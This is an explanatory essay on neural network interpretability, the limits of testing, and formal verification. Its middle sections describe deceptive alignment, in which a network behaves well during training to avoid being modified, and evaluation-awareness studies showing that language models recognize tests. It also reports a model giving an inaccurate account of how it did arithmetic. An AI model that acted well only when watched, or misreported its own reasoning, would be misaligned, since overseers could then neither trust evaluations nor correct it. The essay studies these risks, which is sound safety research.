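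To show that such faint patterns are useful in practice, Ilyas and colleagues changed a photograph of a dog, for example, very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every image looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

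| Training images | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version in the last row, all the dogs might be labeled "cat" and all the cats "ship". A network that had learned the rule a person would learn from these images would have called every real dog a cat and scored close to zero. Instead, the network was right 43.7 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 percent. It must have learned the faint patterns and used them to classify ordinary photographs.

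Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks depend on such patterns, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that produce clean, natural-looking pictures may do so by hiding part of what the network uses. Feature visualization has this problem, since researchers have to suppress fine patterns to get a recognizable image. Ilyas and colleagues thought the remedy was to change how networks are trained.

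The experiment does not rule out all other explanations of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cited work by Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of weights. But the accuracy figures above show that some useful patterns are invisible to people.

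The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described are a problem for the claim that features are understandable, though how serious a problem depends on where a network stores these patterns. They might occupy neurons that nobody has managed to label, or they might be part of neurons with clear labels. The curve detectors' sensitivity to barely visible changes suggests the second possibility. The curve detectors also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations, including that this could be a pattern of the same kind, and doesn't choose between them. The label "curve detector" may therefore correctly describe what mainly activates a neuron but omit something that later layers use.

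### Circuits in language models

At Anthropic, Olah's group turned from image networks to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models. A transformer consists mainly of ordinary layers of neurons, which process each word separately, and attention heads, which copy information from one word to another. Every part adds its output to a shared list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream, which all later parts can read. Any part can therefore directly affect any later part, even many layers away, so there are many more connections to examine than in InceptionV1.

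In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues started with models that had only attention heads and at most two layers, and found a circuit they named an induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again. A head in the first layer has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Curie" is marked with "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in the second layer attends to earlier words marked with "Marie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. The circuit works even for names that did not appear in training.

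Induction heads also occur in large models. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that they form during a short period of training in which the model's error drops visibly, and that there was a fair amount of evidence that a more general version of them lets models learn from examples in their prompts. He also described superposition as a serious obstacle, because language models have far more of it than image networks, which makes their weights harder to read. He thought that the value of his field for safety would depend on solving this problem, because any part of a model left unexplained could always produce unexpected behaviour.

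Anthropic's attribution graphs of March 2025 were an attempt to get around this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applied it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents activations with many features, few of which are active at once. They then run one prompt and hold the attention patterns, which determine the words each head reads from, fixed at their values for that prompt, so each feature's effect on a later one is its activation times a weight, as it was for the curve detectors. The graph shows the strongest of these effects, plus error terms for what the substitute doesn't reproduce.

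For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model had evidently computed the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads read from the words they did. Each graph applies to a single prompt, whereas the 5 × 5 blocks in InceptionV1 describe how two neurons are connected for every image.

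Researchers can still get a fuller account of a single ability if they spend enough time on it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line with a family of features that each respond to a certain range of lengths, much as each curve detector responds to a range of angles. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much space is left. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by altering activations, and also found character sequences that disrupted the count. Their account is convincing, but it covers a very small part of what the model can do.

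### Whether stronger models became clearer

Olah's forecast has had mixed results, partly because it doesn't specify how to measure clarity. Early evidence from image networks supported it. When Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that neurons detect, AlexNet had the fewest, followed by GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, which is roughly their order of accuracy. But in the experiment with mixed images, AlexNet was the closest of the four to human judgement, and the more accurate networks were less likely to classify objects by shape, which is how people classify them.

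The trend in image networks did not last. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people to predict which of two images would activate a neuron more, the same kind of task that Borowski and colleagues had used. They tested nine networks that differed in size, design and training set. Neurons in the newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, and some were harder.

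In language models, the answer depends on whether clarity refers to neurons or directions. The neurons are generally less clear than those of InceptionV1. However, sparse autoencoders found abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, that respond to the same thing in text and pictures. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This is close to what Olah had predicted, since a single concept of "large" is clearer than separate ones for English and French. But researchers can see these features only by training an additional network, and the features it finds depend partly on chance.

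An example from Lindsey and colleagues suggests that methods foreign to people may appear earlier than he expected. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features to estimate the answer and another to find its last digit, then combined the two into 95. People can understand each feature, but few add numbers this way. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the one.

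## Why good test results do not show what was learned

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95 for 36 + 59 was correct, but people who carry the one get 95 too. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which method the model had used. With addition this hardly matters, as long as both methods keep giving the right sum. Safety researchers in the late 2010s worried about networks that pass every test by one method while people rely on them as if they had learned another. The case for looking inside such networks has five steps:

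1. Training selects a network for its behaviour on the training examples.
2. Networks that compute different things can behave identically on all of those examples.
3. The same networks can behave differently on other inputs.
4. Testing can't cover all the inputs that matter.
5. People who want assurance about a network therefore need to know what it computes, or need some substitute for that knowledge.

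### Two networks that agree on every positive number

The two-neuron network for |x| becomes a small family of networks if one of its output weights can vary:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + v · ReLU(−x).

With v = 1 the network computes |x|, and with v = 0 it computes ReLU(x). Suppose a programmer wants |x| but has only positive numbers to train on. The two networks give the same output for every positive number, so they always get the same training score. But at x = −3, the first gives 3 and the second gives 0.

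Training can't find the right v either. For an output y and a desired output d, the derivative of the error with respect to v is (y − d) · ReLU(−x), which is zero whenever x is positive. Gradient descent therefore leaves v at its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, the trained network will be perfect on positive numbers but give 0.9 at x = −3, and more positive examples won't change this. However, a person who reads the weights can see v and work out the mistake without running the network.

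One objection is that training often selects for a network's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Many programmers penalize large weights, which would shrink v towards zero. Training would then settle on ReLU(x) every time, which is not what this programmer wanted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described this kind of structural selection as usually very coarse. It favours simple networks, which helps only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the examples.

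Better data can also help. A single example with x = −3 and a desired output of 3 would give v a nonzero derivative, so training would start to correct it. But Hubinger and colleagues used an imaginary case to show that informative data may not be enough. A program learns to press a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and its reward depends only on the lamp. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the light, not the button. Yet a program that values light and one that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Training compares only their behavior, so it does not favor either program.

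Differences between networks that agree on varied examples can matter for ordinary photographs, as the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag shows. In other cases, the networks may differ only on inputs that nobody will ever use. Zhang and colleagues' network, after all, did well on new images. The argument requires only that some differences matter for ordinary inputs, and it doesn't establish how common they are.

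### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose testers try a network on 10,000 inputs and see no failures. If the network fails on a fraction p of all inputs and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. So at 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

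| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the network may never fail. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A company that sorts holiday photographs can tolerate 3,000 mistakes. The argument is strongest for systems in which a single failure could do irreversible damage.

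The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the programmer above ended up with ReLU(x), and one input in 10,000 is negative in actual use. If testers draw 10,000 inputs from actual use, they have a 63 percent chance of including at least one negative number (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If they draw their tests from the same positive numbers as the training examples, they will never find the fault, and the table will give them unwarranted confidence.

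Besides testing on random inputs, testers can search for inputs that cause failures and train on them (adversarial training), or try to prove that no input in a stated set causes a failure (formal verification). *Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum post from early 2021, argued that neither is enough for advanced systems, though it called its argument "in no way a proof". No one can guarantee that a search will find every kind of failure, and a proof requires a description of the possible inputs, which is hard to give for a system that could encounter almost anything. One reader replied that researchers could instead try to prove something about the program itself, for example that it doesn't pursue long-term goals. That would require knowing what such a property looks like in a network's weights, so it also depends on interpretability.

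### Trust without inspection

Gaps in testing don't by themselves mean that people must understand the computation. LeCun makes the same point with his example of aspirin, and engineers can also limit what a system can do, watch it in use and keep a way to switch it off. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for alignment, and that detecting problems is more important than preventing them. Interpretability clearly isn't sufficient, since someone who finds a fault in a network may not know how to repair it. Whether it's necessary depends on how well the substitutes work, and they work worst on a system that behaves well only when someone is watching.

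A common objection is that people trust one another without inspecting each other's brains. In HackerNoon's *Let’s talk about interpretability, transparency, explainability, and the trust headache*, the data scientist Cassie Kozyrkov called the demand for a mechanism a knee-jerk reaction. She thought a love of mechanism helps people who are looking for ideas in data but misleads people whose goal is performance.

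Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* makes the common argument that people can predict one another because they share experiences and ethical norms and care what others think of them. Asking people for their reasons may help less than it seems. Warwick Business School points out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour without meaning to mislead, and that language models' explanations may be similarly unreliable.

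The comparison with people works best against anyone who demands a full account of every decision, and less well as a defence of testing. An exam for doctors covers a tiny sample of the cases they will see, and examiners accept this because they already know a lot about how people learn. They can assume that a candidate who recognizes pneumonia isn't relying on a copyright tag in the corner of the X-ray. In 2019, nobody had good reason to assume the same of an image classifier. Exams also work badly on people who know what the examiner wants and intend to behave differently afterwards, which is the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

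### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if a trained network had a goal of its own. They called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The researchers thought ordinary image classifiers generally weren't optimizers either.

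Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on an objective chosen by the programmer, such as low error or high reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective. If the resulting network also carries out a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer. The criterion it uses in that search, which no programmer writes, is the mesa-objective, or learned objective. The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what people want, and the inner alignment problem is making the learned objective match the base objective.

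Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. But humans want things such as food and company, which helped their ancestors reproduce, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues meant this only as an illustration and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a program trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. During training, a program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and other red objects, the one that seeks red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will go to a red object instead of the door.

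"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term proxy alignment for cases where the learned objective only correlated with the base objective during training. For example, a cleaning robot might value sweeping a dusty floor. It cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might value having dust in its vacuum cleaner, and clean well until it finds the soil in a potted plant. The paper also describes a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop cleaning once it understood the world better, so an increase in ability would make its behaviour worse.

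### When training might produce an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks favour networks that search. Suppose training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N situations, each of which requires a different strategy. It can prepare a strategy for every situation in advance, or spend f(x) on building a network that does an amount x of optimization by itself in whatever situation it meets. The total applied to each situation is

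(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and training is assumed to find the x that makes this largest.

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model, which they said makes many questionable assumptions, to compare tuning a network for each situation with building one that searches for its own answers. In the model, training has P units of optimization power. Giving the network x units of its own search uses f(x) of them, and the rest is divided equally among N situations. If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², both invented here for illustration, the best x is N/2. For 10 situations, x is 5, and the network's search contributes 5 out of a total of 102.5. For 40 situations, x is 20, and the search contributes 20 out of 35. The more varied the task, the more training benefits in this model from building a network that works out what to do as it runs.

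"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a preference for short programs is likely to favour models that search for solutions, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. A penalty on running time should discourage search, but it could also encourage proxy goals, which are quicker to pursue. For example, a child who wants to avoid pain can react to a stubbed toe immediately. If the child cared only about passing on genes, it would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

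### Deceptive alignment

The most troubling possibility in the paper is a network that has learned what its training rewards, has a different objective, and behaves well to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a robot on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot has five attempts, and training can change it after each of the first two. If it goes to B on either of those, training will change its objective to reaching A. The robot has all this information.

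If the model goes to B on the first attempt, training changes it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the other three. It therefore reaches B more often by going to A until training ends. A tester who watched only the first two attempts would see no mistakes.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gave three conditions under which a network might perform well in training only to avoid being modified. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights. It must have some model of the objective that training is selecting for. And it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, whether or not it really will. The paper did not settle when training would produce such long-term objectives, but described them as most plausible for tasks that require planning from one attempt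 to the next. Knowledge about training seemed easier to acquire. For instance, a network that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about AI systems and use it to learn about its own situation.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered whether further training would remove the problem. Once a network behaves perfectly in training for strategic reasons, its objective no longer affects its score, so further training does little to change that objective. Many objectives fit the training examples, so the one that remains is probably not the intended one. However, a deceptive network has to use some of its computation to look for opportunities to pursue its own objective, which puts it at a disadvantage to a network whose objective is what training rewards. They couldn't say how large that disadvantage would be.

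They think more realistic tests would help only partly, because some differences from actual use are hard to remove. A system in use may run for longer or have real opportunities to do damage. In the grid example, even a robot that couldn't tell which attempt it was on would do best by going to B at random some of the time.

### What researchers had observed by 2019

None of this had happened in a real system. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that their work was "still only speculative" and that the machine learning systems of the time didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They gave theoretical arguments instead of examples because they expected learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. The best chess and Go programs did search through possible moves, but programmers had written the search by hand. The closest thing to a learned optimizer appeared in two studies, in which researchers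 claimed that a network trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) had acquired a learning procedure of its own.

It would have been hard to recognize a network that was an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers by their internal structure rather than their behaviour, but says that researchers had neither a precise general definition nor good enough interpretability methods to check for one. The paper discusses selecting networks partly for what goes on inside them, but describes this as out of reach for the same reason.

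Researchers had plenty of evidence that networks with equal scores can compute different things, including the random-label experiment and the horse classifier, which had learned a proxy in the everyday sense, without any search or goal. They had only arguments for the claim that a network might hide its objective on purpose.

### CoinRun

In 2021, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of a misgeneralized goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

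In another experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

These results closely match the red-door example, and they show that a system can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong thing. They don't show that the agents were optimizers, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour without any search or internal goal. The agents weren't deceptive either, since anyone who moved the coin could see the fault at once. The failure became less common when the researchers also varied the coin's position in some of the training levels. Better data is a good remedy for this kind of failure, provided that someone anticipates what needs to vary.

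### Shah's dissent

Some people in the safety community accepted much of this argument but were still fairly optimistic. In August 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" estimate of a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without further efforts by longtermists, who give priority to humanity's long-term future. The estimate left out other ways AI could lead to extinction, and he made it before taking other researchers' opinions into account.

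His main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually. Systems would then fail in limited ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the underlying problems because nobody wants to die. He compared this to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were unfair. He put the chance of doom at about 70 percent if a system instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he had little confidence in that number.

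Shah's next reason was that more powerful systems would be easier to interpret, because they would learn to use concepts that people also find useful. He imagined using feature visualization to find a neuron that detects whether one person is trying to deceive another. His view is close to Olah's forecast, which he hadn't yet heard about. Later evidence for that forecast is mixed.

He also doubted the assumption, common in arguments for AI risk, that future systems would divide neatly into an objective and a body of knowledge. He expected them to use a mixture of rules of thumb, as humans do, and humans can be talked into changing their goals. But if advanced AI arrived within two decades by roughly the existing methods, he thought it about 70 percent likely to be a learned optimizer.

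In an interview, Rohin Shah agreed that a disaster would almost certainly involve deception, but said he would be surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less harmful way. When he discussed the interview in his newsletter about five months later, he wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting such warning signs and from weaknesses in the arguments for risk. The same issue summarizes an interview with Adam Gleave, another researcher, who said he would worry more if there were evidence or solid theory behind ideas such as inner optimizers.

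Shah's optimism requires developers to respond to a warning sign by finding out why the system misbehaved, not only by stopping the behaviour. One reader of the newsletter objected that machine learning has a culture of "apply random fixes until something looks like it works". Hubinger and colleagues had already described how such a fix could backfire. If training punishes a system for deception that people noticed, the system may learn to plan better and stop making noticeable mistakes. Tools for looking inside a network would help developers find the cause, although Shah didn't think the tools needed to work perfectly.

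### Models that recognize tests

A deceptive network would need a way to tell when it is safe to misbehave. In 2019 this ability was an assumption, but researchers have since measured how well language models recognize when they are being tested, which they call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early case, in which Claude 3 Opus remarked without prompting that it might be taking a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models recognize tests better, and that the improvement follows a regular curve.

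In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest, and among Anthropic's models the score rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

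These scores depend on the method. Questions that worked best for one model could work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. They also found that 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from differences in which AI model wrote the replies. Every judge model rated conversations with Claude models as more real, which could distort a comparison between judges.

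Li and colleagues measured what models can recognize when asked. A model that isn't asked may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave no differently. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. However, they cite several studies in which researchers changed how safely a model behaved by altering activations related to test recognition, so recognition does affect at least some models' behavior. A model that thinks a situation is artificial may behave better, or it may behave worse because nothing is at stake.

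Reading a model's responses isn't a reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. They found a direction in the activations that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But when they gave the models 1,000 test questions three times each, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. A question's position along that direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

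The evidence that these models can recognize tests is weaker than the scores make it seem. At some layers, the direction did worse than guessing at telling test questions from everyday conversation. It may also partly track style, since the two are written differently. However, when Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of four of the models towards the test side, those models tended to mention tests more, so the direction does affect what they write.

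Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output too often included statements that it was being tested.

The calculation for 10,000 tests is less reliable if the model can recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of the 10,000 tests, it treats the other 1,000 as real, and testers should see about ten failures. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, it treats only ten as real, and testers will most likely see no failures. They would conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.03 percent, or 3,000 failures in ten million uses, when the true number could be 100,000.

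## Mathematical proof and the search for failures

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, asked how to ensure that a powerful system would never fail catastrophically on untested inputs. He named three techniques: adversarial training, formal verification and interpretability. Interpretability might let people identify the conditions under which a network would misbehave, even if they couldn't create them in a test.

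Christiano was mainly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do something actively bad rather than making an honest mistake. He thought all three techniques were very difficult but hoped they would work in combination. A year later, DeepMind (2019) published a similar list that included adversarial testing, formal verification and "robust learning" but did not mention interpretability. If proof or search had been enough, people could have relied on networks like InceptionV1 without knowing what the hidden neurons do.

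### Bounds on the |x| network

A verifier starts with a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for all of them. Suppose someone wants to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, one layer at a time.

| | Lowest | Highest |
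|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 3 |

The network computes |x|, so its true range is 0 to 2. The method gets 3 by adding each neuron's highest value, although the first neuron reaches 2 only at x = 2 and the second reaches 1 only at x = −1. It keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not account for both depending on the same x. The bound of 3 is valid, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.5.

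The looseness grows with depth. Suppose two more neurons take this output, y, and compute |y − 1|. The true range of y is 0 to 2, so the result is between 0 and 1. But the method's range for y is 0 to 3, so it puts y − 1 between −1 and 2 and again calculates a range of 0 to 3 for the result. The calculated range was 1.5 times as wide as the true one after the first step, and is now three times as wide.

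Splitting the problem into cases removes the error, since the output is at most 1 for x below zero and at most 2 otherwise. This proves the property, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a method exact if it always determines whether a property holds, and conservative if it may fail to certify a property that does hold. The paper reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

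### Collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and were considering replacing it with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

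In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for inputs that would violate ten properties of these networks. Each ReLU has two cases, and checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations one by one would be impossible. Their algorithm treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if five repairs haven't settled it. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled the rest.

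| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
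| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Found a violation in the one network tested | 11 hours |

These proofs cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, whereas an earlier certification procedure relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. The violation in the last row was a real fault. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

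The proofs have limits too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding errors, but they couldn't guarantee that every result was sound. They also didn't prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. They showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

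Another of the ten properties was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The algorithm had worked correctly, but they later concluded that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour whatever advice they had just given.

### The price of a certificate

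For image classifiers, researchers mostly tried to prove robustness, meaning that the predicted class of a given image stays the same when each pixel is changed by no more than a small limit ε. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a network still classified correctly after a standard attack of 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

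Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the bounds in the training error, so that gradient descent would find weights that made them tight. The method was fast, but it made the networks much less accurate on difficult images. In this table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.

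| Images and limit ε, as a share of the brightness range | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, training with bounds | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10% | 99.35% | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.8% | 83.34% | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 3.1% | 83.34% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 0.4% | 51.16% | 15.96% | 6.13% |

The last network had 8 million parameters and was the largest that anyone had meaningfully certified. Its certified accuracy was far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing, but a classifier that is wrong five times out of six would have little practical use.

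Cohen and colleagues achieved better results on full-sized ImageNet photographs by giving up certainty. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs a classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, so a size of 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

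For changes of up to 0.5, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. For changes of up to 3, the figures were 12 and 44 percent. The probabilities come from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the user can make that chance as small as desired.

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the classifier's weights or design, so it can provide some assurance about a classifier that nobody understands. But the guarantee covers only small changes to particular photographs. A certified classifier could still recognize horses by a photographer's copyright tag, because changes too small to remove the tag wouldn't affect its answer.

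### Properties that nobody could write down

A proof needs a property stated in terms that the verifier can use. For ACAS Xu, every input is a physical quantity with a known meaning, and the lookup table already gave the desired advice. For photographs, researchers could define robustness because a person had labelled each test image, and the label should still apply to images that look the same. But they couldn't state that a network recognizes every dog, because that would require defining a dog in terms of pixels. "Acts as its users intend" is even harder to define for a system that reads and writes text.

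Christiano considered this a more serious obstacle than the size of networks. One of his suggestions was to use a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, and to verify that a faster network never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic. This moves the problem to the slow model, which people would need some other reason to trust. A critic objected that verification would need to run the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that the extra computation might be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the network's main task is hard.

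Knowing a network's internal concepts could help engineers write the specification. Suppose researchers had found a direction in a driving network's activations that reliably represents a person in the road. An engineer could then require that whenever the activation along this direction is above 0.8, the output for braking is above 0.9. This is a simple numerical condition, like those Katz and colleagues checked, and the verifier would need to examine only the layers after the one containing that direction.

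However, such a proof would be useful only to the extent that the direction's label is accurate. The proof would still be valid if the direction also responded to lamp posts or missed people lying down, but the car would brake for the lamp posts and might not stop for the people. The researchers would have to show that the label is accurate for all the inputs that matter. The work on InceptionV1's curve detectors shows how hard that can be even for a simple visual feature.

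### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training doesn't need a written definition of failure if a person or another model can recognize failures. The adversary may be a program that alters images or a person who writes difficult prompts. Developers add the failures it finds to the training examples, retrain the network and repeat the search.

When the adversary stops finding failures, the network may have none left, or the remaining ones may be too hard for this adversary to find. Christiano illustrated the second possibility by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, so a developer who gave up after a few months would miss the 30th. But if a million copies were in use and each encountered failures as fast as the search did, one of them would reach the 30th in about 18 minutes.

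Redwood Research, a safety organization in California, tried the method on a language task, treating any failure as if it would be a disaster. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used one model to continue stories and a second, a classifier, to reject any continuation in which somebody gets injured. People then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, some of them using software that helped them search for such examples. The researchers retrained the classifier on the examples that fooled it.

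In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divided the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credited to Christiano. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether a system's action was good, which makes the system hard to train. The second, which the Redwood project addressed, is avoiding rare catastrophes. Injuries in stories suited the project because people can recognize them fairly easily.

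After adversarial training, people who used the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. People without tools took three times as long as before. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text, and the researchers could set it to reject anything remotely doubtful without making the stories much worse. These are improvements, but a person with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the field needed stronger tools for adversaries and better ways to measure very high reliability before anyone could confidently rule out a catastrophe.

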